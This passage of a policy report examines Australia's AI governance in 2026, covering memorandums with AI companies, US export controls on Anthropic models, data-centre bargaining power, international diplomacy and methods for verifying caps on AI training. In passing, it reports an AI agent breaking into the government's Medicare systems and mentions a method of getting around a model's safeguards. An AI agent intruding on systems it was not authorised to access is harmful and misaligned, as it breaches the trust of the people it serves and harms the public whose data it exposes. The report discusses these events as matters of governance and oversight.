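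Microsoft signed a similar memorandum on 23 April. The *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) is more specific about safety. The company will exchange methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and intends to study with the institute how users become emotionally dependent on companion chatbots. This agreement has no legal effect either. Microsoft has a separate agreement with the Department of Home Affairs on secure cloud services and cybersecurity.

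OpenAI's known agreements in Australia are with parties other than the federal government. In August the South Australian premier, Peter Malinauskas, signed a memorandum with the company on skills, research and investment. Country News' *Premier pens deal with ChatGPT developer on US trip* reported that it was believed to be the first between an Australian state or territory and a major AI company. OpenAI also plans a large computing campus in Sydney with the data-centre firm NEXTDC, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI announces raft of partnerships with Australian companies*. Neither deal was designed to give the federal government information about misbehaving models.

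Britain has memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Merchant (2026) considered them stronger than Australia's because each company agreed to deploy its AI inside government. But the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is also voluntary and not legally binding, so legal force probably does not explain Britain's better access to models.

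### The rapid review's advice on AI firms

The first two recommendations of the rapid review concern relations with developers. In the first, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advised the government to use secondments, work with OpenAI's Australian Taskforce, and exchange more information with developers through expert forums and technical work.

The taskforce will consist of local experts who do not work for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). They were due to propose better reporting rules, and ways to secure government systems, before the end of 2026. OpenAI also offered Australian governments and businesses credits from a billion-dollar cyber defence fund.

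Secondments to AI companies could teach officials things that no memorandum covers, such as how a company decides whether an agent's odd behaviour is worth investigating. They would also give officials contacts at the company, and the company contacts in Canberra. Placements with the teams that investigate incidents would be the most useful, but companies would probably be most reluctant to let outsiders join those teams.

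The second recommendation is that the government keep encouraging frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, "to maximise leverage". A company with staff and equipment in the country has more to lose by defying a regulator, and research done in Australia would be easier to regulate than research in California. But penalising a laboratory also carries a risk for a government that has worked hard to attract it. A small safety team gives Australia little leverage, because the company can move it.

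### What the Five Eyes share

On 22 June 2026 cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries jointly warned that AI was rapidly increasing cyber risk. The signatories included Stephanie Crowe, head of the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, and leaders of the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Cyber Daily's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026). They wrote that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and leaves defenders less time to fix a flaw after someone finds it. Their advice repeated much of the Signals Directorate's April guidance and told organisations to deal with unsupported technology and tighten control over who can log in.

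This advice is useful, but any business could read it. The partners also share intelligence, and they compare ways of protecting critical infrastructure through a forum called the Critical 5. But the partnership gives Australia no right of access to an American company's models. When the allied agencies issued their warning, the Medicare breach was four days old, but OpenAI had not yet found it, so the agencies could not have passed on a report of it.

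When the agencies issued their warning, the US government was barring all foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* reports that the ban made no exception for the Five Eyes. The UK AI Security Institute lost access too, although it had helped Anthropic test the safeguards of one of the models before release, so even the ally with the best technical relationship could lose access in a day.

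Merchant thinks Australia could convene the Five Eyes partners' safety institutes to test the hacking abilities of openly available models, then combine the results with intelligence about how adversaries might use them. Open models would suit this work because nobody could refuse the testers access. Merchant would also narrow the Australian institute's mission to national security, which would mean less work on present harms.

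### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and access to them.

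Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the method used to find only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

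The US government ended the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected companies and agencies, all of them American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide by 1 July. Australian agencies did not regain Mythos at that point, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic’s Fable AI but not Mythos*.

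The order probably did little harm to most Australian users. They could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors, and Fable had been available for only three days when it was withdrawn. The order also inconvenienced Americans, which gave the US government a reason to end it quickly. The arrangement of 26 June is a more worrying precedent for Australia, because it restored the stronger model to Americans while foreigners waited. The United States could keep a restriction like that in place for much longer with little harm to its own users.

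To reduce this risk, Merchant proposed that Australia seek an exemption from controls on frontier models. AUKUS, Australia's defence partnership with Britain and the United States, set a precedent by allowing much defence trade without licences. The exemption could form part of a technology agreement that Australia and the United States are negotiating. Merchant wants this agreement not to depend on other negotiations, because the United States was able to suspend Britain's equivalent agreement by tying it to progress in unrelated trade talks.

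### Whether agencies need the most advanced models

According to iTnews, a protective security advisory that Australian government agencies must follow advises them that they do not need the most advanced models. The advisory, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026), predicts a "vulnerability storm", in which frontier AI makes old weaknesses more dangerous, and calls security fundamentals the government's most effective defence. It does not ban AI tools, and the Signals Directorate's companion guidance recommends that agencies adopt them after securing their basic systems.

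Merchant disagrees about the value of the best models, arguing that if attackers get a model as capable as Mythos, defenders will need an equally capable one to find and repair the same flaws. The disagreement may be largely about timing. An agency with unsupported software and too many public websites can make itself much safer without Mythos. Once it has fixed those problems, the remaining flaws are harder to find, and a better model becomes more useful.

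The advisory also covers only the protection of agencies' systems. The Australian institute cannot assess a frontier model's capabilities by testing an older model. An ordinary department could tolerate a ban for a month, but the same ban might leave the institute unable to advise ministers about the model that worried the United States.

### Land and energy as bargaining power

Two weeks after the controls ended, Albanese said in a speech that Australia could set the terms for AI. Anthropic and Microsoft have accepted some of those terms by agreeing to follow the data-centre expectations before these had any legal force.

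But the government also wanted the companies to invest in Australia. Encouraging Anthropic to do so was the first aim listed in the briefing for the Amodei meeting. At the time, Anthropic was building its own data centres only in the United States. In 2025 OpenAI lobbied in Australia for tax breaks for businesses that adopt AI and for access to government data, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI season*.

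Australia's bargaining power depends on how easily companies can go elsewhere. Merchant reports that the largest US cloud companies had publicly announced investments of about US$36.2 billion in India, US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$16.5 billion in Australia. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand also host large facilities. The announced investments are mostly for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Companies can do that in many countries, so Australia can't demand much more than its rivals do.

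Hosting the training of new models may give Australia more leverage. Training needs enormous amounts of power, and connecting a new data centre to the grid in Virginia takes four to seven years. The US government must also trust the host country, because a model may develop dangerous abilities during training. Merchant considers Canada the closest rival within the Five Eyes, since electricity is expensive in Britain and too scarce in New Zealand. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* also proposed that Australia offer to host the training of American models to relieve the US grid. Albanese's copyright promise to artists could hinder this.

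Some countries that compete with Australia for data centres receive access to models as part of the deal. A briefing released by Australia's Department of Finance described Stargate UAE, an OpenAI project announced in May 2025. The project combines frontier-scale computing in the United Arab Emirates with secure access to advanced models, in coordination with the US government. OpenAI also approached Australia that year, seeking a meeting about local data centres and a customised ChatGPT for citizens, according to emails released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Australia's data-centre expectations include power and water commitments but not access to models.

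Albanese's argument is therefore strongest for the buildings. Australia can refuse planning approval to a company that will not pay for new electricity supply. It could also make approval depend on the company reserving computing capacity for hospitals or government agencies at an agreed price, as Merchant suggested. But controlling the land gives Australia little protection against an order like the US government's in June, which bound Anthropic wherever its computers were.

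Minerals might carry more weight with the United States itself. Merchant estimated that by 2030 Australian-owned or Australian-sourced production could supply about 68 per cent of the neodymium and praseodymium processed outside China, if every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity. Data-centre equipment uses magnets made from these metals. Merchant also argued that Australia, as a close ally, could not credibly threaten to withhold supplies and would have to use them to win goodwill.

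### Which computing has to be local

Most AI use does not need a local data centre. A shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements loses little if the model runs in Singapore. Merchant recommends running models on secure equipment inside Australia for sensitive government and commercial work. Such work might include intelligence analysis, or a hospital system that has to keep working if an overseas connection fails.

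Having a data centre in Australia does not ensure Australian control, however. Amazon Web Services will operate the government's $2 billion Top Secret cloud, which is due to open in 2027, and Australia has no alternative at that level of secrecy. The Strategist's *Australia just learned an old lesson from the AI age* pointed out that the June order applied to people based on their citizenship. It compared this with Australia's decision to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network, which was based on who could disrupt the network rather than where the equipment was.

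Full independence would be extremely expensive. Merchant cited an estimate of around US$500 billion for developing frontier AI, while an Australian proposal would spend up to $5 billion on government-owned "AI factories". Even an Australian-owned data centre would need American-designed chips. QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* nevertheless called for a sovereign AI plan with a budget and deadlines. Keeping a downloadable model running on local machines for essential services would be a cheaper precaution. It would be less capable than frontier models, but no foreign government could switch it off remotely.

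### Whether close ties weaken oversight

Australia plans to regulate the same companies it wants to learn from. Microsoft is a research partner of the Australian institute, an investor in data centres and a major government supplier, with a five-year sourcing agreement that began in July, according to Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework*. The institute is part of the same department that negotiated the Anthropic memorandum and briefed ministers on attracting Anthropic's investment. An official there could reasonably worry that a harsh test result would upset a negotiation elsewhere in the department.

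OpenAI's taskforce has a similar problem, because the company set up the group that would propose rules for reporting incidents like its own. The members may be independent of the company, but they rely on it for at least some of their information. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that Albanese called the company "constructive and open" while his government was still considering criminal charges. Free credits could also leave agencies relying on OpenAI's tools to defend themselves against incidents that OpenAI might cause.

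The government would have less information if it kept its distance from the companies. The memorandums include one protection, a statement that they give the companies no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. The companies also accept some binding rules. At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, joined OpenAI in welcoming mandatory incident reporting, Information Age reported.

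The Medicare breach suggests that goodwill is a poor substitute for such a duty, since Marles says he was not told of it even when he met Altman. A legal duty would make the government less dependent on friendly relations for bad news, and secondments could focus on technical learning. The government could reduce the remaining risk by publishing who funds the taskforce and temporarily barring returning secondees from decisions about their former hosts.

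## Whether a safety body raises Australia's standing abroad

Supporters of the Australian AI Safety Institute expected it to increase Australia's influence abroad and make AI safer at home. In November 2025 Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors said a world-leading institute would put the country "on the path to global leadership", Information Age reported. The institute opened only in June 2026, so much of this is still a prediction. Australia had joined most of the relevant international groups before it opened, so those memberships are poor evidence of what the institute has added.

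### Five claimed benefits

The simplest argument is that a safety body makes Australia more credible. At Seoul in 2024, Australia supported efforts to create safety institutes, and other governments are more likely to trust a country that acts on its statements. Good Ancestors made a similar case that year in evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, summarised in its *Cyber Security Legislative Package*. Good Ancestors listed the commitments Australia had already made, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. It urged the government to move from acknowledging risks to acting on them, partly by founding an institute. Opening one removed an embarrassment, but that benefit comes only once. Australia's policy on AI rules has also changed direction twice since 2024, which makes the country a less predictable partner.

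Another claimed benefit is influence over how countries test AI. Governments at the Seoul summit wanted safety institutes to develop compatible testing guidelines, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. A country that helps write a test can make sure the test covers local concerns, and its regulator can later use foreign results with more confidence. When ministers announced the Australian institute, they said it would work with its counterparts overseas.

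An institute might also get information earlier, because a company that trusts the institute's testers may tell them about a dangerous ability before releasing a model. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland told Information Age that the institute needed a leader with "credibility in Silicon Valley" who could negotiate with companies for access. But OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to Services Australia, not to the institute, which had been open for three months by then.

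The government is also interested in influence in the Indo-Pacific. In May 2026 the foreign affairs and industry departments helped hold a dialogue on this in Canberra, which the United States Studies Centre's *Shaping the future of AI* describes. Neighbours without their own testers could rely on Australian advice, and might then write rules that resemble Australia's. However, they may want other help more. In consultations before a UN dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. Papua New Guinea, for example, might value training for its officials, or a test of chatbots in Tok Pisin, more than a report on a model's hacking skills. Larger institutes are unlikely to test chatbots in Tok Pisin, so that work could suit a small Australian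 institute.

The last claim is that good rules attract investors. In his July speech Albanese said that a single national framework would "enhance our appeal to international investors", partly by speeding up approvals. He was talking about the planned standards. An advisory institute could not speed up approvals in the same way, because it has no power to approve data centres. It could attract investment indirectly if foreign regulators accepted its tests, since companies would not have to repeat them. The Business Council of Australia had called for an institute, so big business apparently did not expect one to deter investment.

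### What Australia could join without an institute

The period before June 2026 offers a rough comparison.

| | Before the institute opened | Since it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Summits and joint statements | Signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris | Signed the leaders' call of September 2026 |
| International Network | Founding member; joined tests with help from outside researchers | Contributed to the first guidance document |
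| United Nations | The foreign minister addressed the Security Council on AI | The Prime Minister addressed the General Assembly on AI |
| Agreements on safety | Anthropic, Microsoft, Britain and Canada | None announced with another frontier developer |
| Unreleased models | No known access | No known access |
| G7 talks on AI | Not a member | Not a member |

Australia could therefore already speak about AI safety abroad and sign international statements without an institute. Foreign Minister Penny Wong warned of "great dangers if we fail to act now" in her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025), two months before the government announced the institute. Good Ancestors had also suggested in 2024 that Australian scientists take part in international dialogues on AI safety, including with China, and the scientists did not need a government institute to do so.

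The agreements are the best evidence that the institute raised Australia's standing abroad. All four came after the government announced the institute, and both company memorandums describe work with it. Companies and allies may have wanted an Australian partner with its own staff before promising technical exchanges. But the government was also seeking AI investment at the time, which gave Anthropic and Microsoft another reason to sign.

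In June 2026 G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. At the time, the US government was barring foreigners from Anthropic's best models. Australia is not a G7 member, and the institute cannot change that. But the institute might help Australia qualify if the scheme ever extends beyond the G7, because the United States would want to know that a partner could handle the models securely.

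### Albanese's AI diplomacy

In September 2026 Albanese made AI a main theme of a trip to California and the UN General Assembly in New York. He said middle powers had an important role in reducing AI's risks and called the United States and China "the big two giants", according to Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026). Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he wanted the two countries to agree to a pact like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with rules to keep humans in control. That treaty mainly stops states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, so a pact in which the two leading powers restrained themselves would be more like the arms-reduction treaties between Washington and Moscow.

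On 21 September Albanese signed a joint statement, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories wanted:

- companies to carry out mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access
- governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to "trusted evaluation"
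- UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The Finnish president's website listed leaders or ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The website's list did not include the United States or China, and it included only half of the International Network's ten members. Finland and Norway started the initiative without belonging to the network in their own right, so a country can lead this kind of diplomacy without a prominent safety institute.

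The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, the day Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach. Australia is not on the council. White reported in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke at the meeting. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the risks were bigger than any one company. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought each government should decide how to put standards into its own law, but wanted countries to agree on what counts as good evidence, safeguards and oversight. France called for independent evaluations and clear liability for cyber incidents involving AI. Altman's suggestion supports the case for safety institutes, because much of the International Network's work is agreeing on what counts as good evidence.

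The next day Albanese told the General Assembly that the breach was unacceptable and that countries should "shape AI development rather than be passively shaped by it", Pearlman reported. The breach probably did more than the institute to get people to listen to him, because few other leaders could describe an AI agent breaking into their own government's systems.

Albanese also cited Australia's work on AI risks and its social media age limit in his campaign for a Security Council seat in 2029 and 2030. The vote is due in mid-2028. The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) reported that Australia and Finland were the only candidates for the two seats available to their group of countries. If no other country enters, winning a seat will be weak evidence that AI policy increased Australia's influence.

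### The social media age limit as a precedent

Albanese's favourite example of Australian leadership is the ban on social media accounts for children under 16. In July he said that more than 20 countries had followed, but he did not name them, and his figure included laws still in preparation as well as those in force. His phrase "age restrictions" could also cover weaker measures, such as requiring parental consent.

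Some evidence suggests that Australia influenced these countries. Albanese hosted an event for world leaders at the UN in September 2025 to showcase the law, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Addressing world challenges at the United Nations General Assembly*. De Silva reported in *PM Anthony Albanese to address UN General assembly* that Albanese was trying to persuade other countries to follow Australia. Albanese later said that governments had sought Australia out to learn about its approach.

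But other governments acted on the idea first. France passed a law in 2023 to require parental consent for users under 15, and Florida passed a ban for children under 14 in March 2024, six months before Albanese announced his. Governments in many countries were responding to the same worries about children's mental health. Australia probably made a national ban at 16 look politically possible and sped up laws that some countries would have passed anyway. Showing a larger influence would require finding foreign bills that copied the Australian design, or ministers who changed their minds because of it.

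The spread of age limits also does not show that they work. The Australian ban took effect in December 2025, so countries that followed by July 2026 had at most seven months of results, too little to learn much about its effect on children's mental health. Closed accounts would show that companies are complying, but not whether children have opened new ones or moved to other apps. Albanese also said that Apple's executive chairman, Tim Cook, had called Australia's social media policies "world leading". This is Albanese's account of the conversation, and Apple runs no large social network, so the ban affects it little.

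Even if Australia deserves most of the credit for age limits, that gives limited reason to expect the same influence from the AI institute. Australia influenced other countries with a law and a regulator to enforce it, whereas the institute is an advisory body. The planned AI standards are more likely to repeat that success, but they face more competition because governments looking for a model can already choose the EU's rules or California's. Pearlman reported that analysts considered Australia a leader on social media safety but slow to keep up with AI.

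### A proposal to verify AI agreements

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an article of 28 September 2026, proposed more specifically that Australia could help develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement on AI. It argued that companies and countries in a race will not slow down alone, so they need an agreement, such as a cap on the computing power used to train new models. Each side would then need proof that the others were complying.

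The article gave several reasons why Australia would suit this work:

- It has no frontier developers to protect, and no frontier programme that could benefit from a rival's secrets.
- In 1996 it rescued the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, after one country had blocked the text in talks that required consensus, by taking the draft to the UN General Assembly.
- It hosts 21 of that treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country.
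- The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) already handles the country's nuclear and chemical obligations and researches new ways to verify them.
- Researchers could test their methods in some of Australia's 160 data centres, or build equipment into the 90 in development.

ASNO does not work on AI, and the AI institute is not explicitly responsible for verifying agreements. The Lowy Institute article therefore called for the two to jointly plan a research programme open to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators. Companies could volunteer to install measuring equipment.

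There is demand for such work. In Pacing the Frontier (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The leaders' call that Albanese signed a week before the Lowy article also mentioned verification, so he could present a research programme as a way to act on that call.

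The argument about neutrality is less convincing. The Lowy article acknowledged that China is unlikely to consider a US ally neutral. It would have particular reason to worry that what Australian inspectors learned would reach Washington through the Five Eyes. Australia's other advantage, its lack of frontier laboratories, would also shrink if Albanese succeeded in attracting them. Singapore has no formal alliance with the United States and ran much of the International Network's testing, so China and the United States might both accept it more easily.

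### How inspectors would check a cap on training

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three tasks that inspectors might face:

- **Locating the computers.** Inspectors would compare each country's list of data centres with other evidence, such as chip sales and satellite images, to look for missing sites.
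- **Checking what known computers are doing.** They would have to distinguish a large training run from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions.
- **Confirming that model evaluations are genuine.** Otherwise a company could let inspectors test a harmless model and then use a different one.

Measuring a data centre's electricity use could help with the second task. During training, thousands of chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this about once a second, so electricity use rises and falls in a regular pulse. Answering customers' questions produces a more irregular pattern. A meter on the power supply could record the difference without relying on the operator's software.

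Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this idea on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method follows the pulse even when its speed drifts. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. Kimpson works at the University of Melbourne, so Australia already has some expertise in the field.

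The researchers then tried eight ways to hide the training. Only one defeated the method, by making the amount of work in each step vary greatly. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale training, hiding also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing power to reach the same result.

The full-day test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, inspectors watching all 160 Australian data centres would get a false alarm about once a week, which a small team could investigate. The real rate might be higher, because other machines with a regular cycle can look like training. Australian data centres would be good places to measure how often this happens. To find out how often the method misses real training, researchers would also need a site that trains large models.

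The same researchers were less optimistic about measuring how much work a data centre has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explained that the energy needed for one calculation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Suppose an honest calculation can use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, and the operator declares 100 calculations. Inspectors would have to accept any reading up to 150 units. If the operator did the declared work with 100 units, it could use the other 50 for secret calculations. At half a unit each, that would be enough for another 100, provided the machine had time to do them.

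The researchers measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. One schedule, designed to use the expected amount of energy, hid at least 41 per cent. The limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 per cent in the most restricted case, when inspectors had further powers such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions.

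This is a problem for the Lowy article's example, a cap on computing power. A meter may show that a data centre is training a model, but enforcing a cap also requires knowing how much computing the training used. Inspectors would need the operator's records and probably access to its computers, which rivals would be more reluctant to allow than a meter. A ban on any large training at a particular site would be easier to check.

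### How far the arms-control comparison holds

The political problem is similar in both cases: each side fears that the other will cheat or use inspections to spy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how Soviet objections to on-site inspections obstructed agreements during the Cold War. The agreements that the two sides reached in the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and intelligence. Even a legal right to inspect may not be enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of a suspected site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no such inspection has ever taken place.

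Australia's geography made it very useful to the nuclear test-ban treaty, but would be little help in checking an AI agreement. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the earth, so a station in the Northern Territory can help to detect a test on another continent. Training a model produces no comparable signal abroad, so the monitoring equipment has to be at the data centre, and most frontier training takes place in the United States and China.

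Nuclear inspectors can also look for unusual materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes environmental samples that may contain traces of undeclared activity, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out that computing power is much more "dual-use" (usable for both harmless and dangerous purposes) than nuclear material. Because AI chips have so many ordinary uses, finding a building full of them would reveal little about whether its owner had broken an agreement.

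The events of 1996 support a modest version of the proposal. Australia got the General Assembly to adopt the test-ban treaty, but it has still not entered into force because the United States, China and several other necessary countries have not ratified it. An AI agreement without the United States and China would cover very little frontier training. But the treaty's monitoring stations operate anyway, so verification technology can be useful before an agreement is binding. Australia therefore has a good case for funding research on AI verification, though less reason to expect to become the inspector.

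Another Lowy Institute article, *The AI alarm is loud. The incident response is too quiet*, published two weeks later, described a slowdown as unrealistic and recommended better detection and reporting of AI misbehaviour instead. Incident reporting is probably the better first priority for Australia, because the country has already suffered an incident and can act without an agreement between Washington and Beijing. It could still run a small research programme on verification.

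### A small market and an unwilling ally

The most practical objection to Australian leadership is that a company that disliked Australia's rules could withdraw a product and lose little of its worldwide revenue. Google has said that a new Australian internet safety bill could cut off under-18s from Gmail, according to a headline beside iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Such a warning may be partly a negotiating tactic, but if a company did withdraw a major product, other governments might see Australia as an example to avoid.

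Trade with the United States is another concern. Trump has called concerns about AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". At the G7 summit in June, his government made clear that it opposed some kinds of multilateral agreement, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Australia's planned obligations would apply to frontier developers of any nationality, but most of those affected would be American, so his government could call the obligations unfair too.

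Albanese has promised to consult trading partners on the standards, which may reduce the risk. Other proposals would provoke Washington more directly. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that in October local technology companies and AI experts urged the government to buy from Australian suppliers, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. Such a preference would openly discriminate against foreign companies, which a safety test need not do.

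The institute is unlikely to cause much friction, because it cannot fine anyone and its American counterpart belongs to the same network. The proposed regulator carries more risk because it could penalise American companies. It is also more likely to change how they behave, so Australia may have to choose between avoiding friction and having influence.

Critics can also argue that much of Australia's international activity is symbolic, since the leaders' call created no obligations and the network cannot bind its members. Another Lowy Institute article, *Australia’s AI edge is staying ready, not leading the race*, argued that AI institutions can now change as fast as the technology, so Australia should concentrate on adapting to them rather than trying to lead.

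### What real influence would look like

Reputation is hard to measure, and governments rarely admit that another country changed their minds, but some kinds of evidence are much better than others.

| Claimed benefit | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Australia signs another joint statement | Another government changes its policy and cites Australia's work |
| A say in test methods | A guidance document lists Australia as a contributor | Other institutes adopt a test that Australian staff designed |
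| Earlier information | A company signs a memorandum | A company shows the institute an unreleased model and fixes a fault it finds |
| Regional influence | Neighbours attend a conference in Canberra | A neighbour asks for a test and uses the result in a rule or purchase |
| Investor confidence | An executive praises Australian policy | Investment grows faster than in similar countries after the rules take effect |
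| Verification | The government funds a research programme | American and Chinese experts both accept an Australian method |

Little of the strong evidence is public yet, which is unsurprising six months after the institute opened. Some of it may never be published, because companies usually insist on confidentiality when they share unreleased models. The institute could partly solve this by publishing yearly totals, such as how many models it tested before release, how many faults developers fixed as a result and how many foreign governments asked for its help. Those totals would not reveal any company's secrets. If they stayed near zero for several years, claims of global leadership would be hard to defend.
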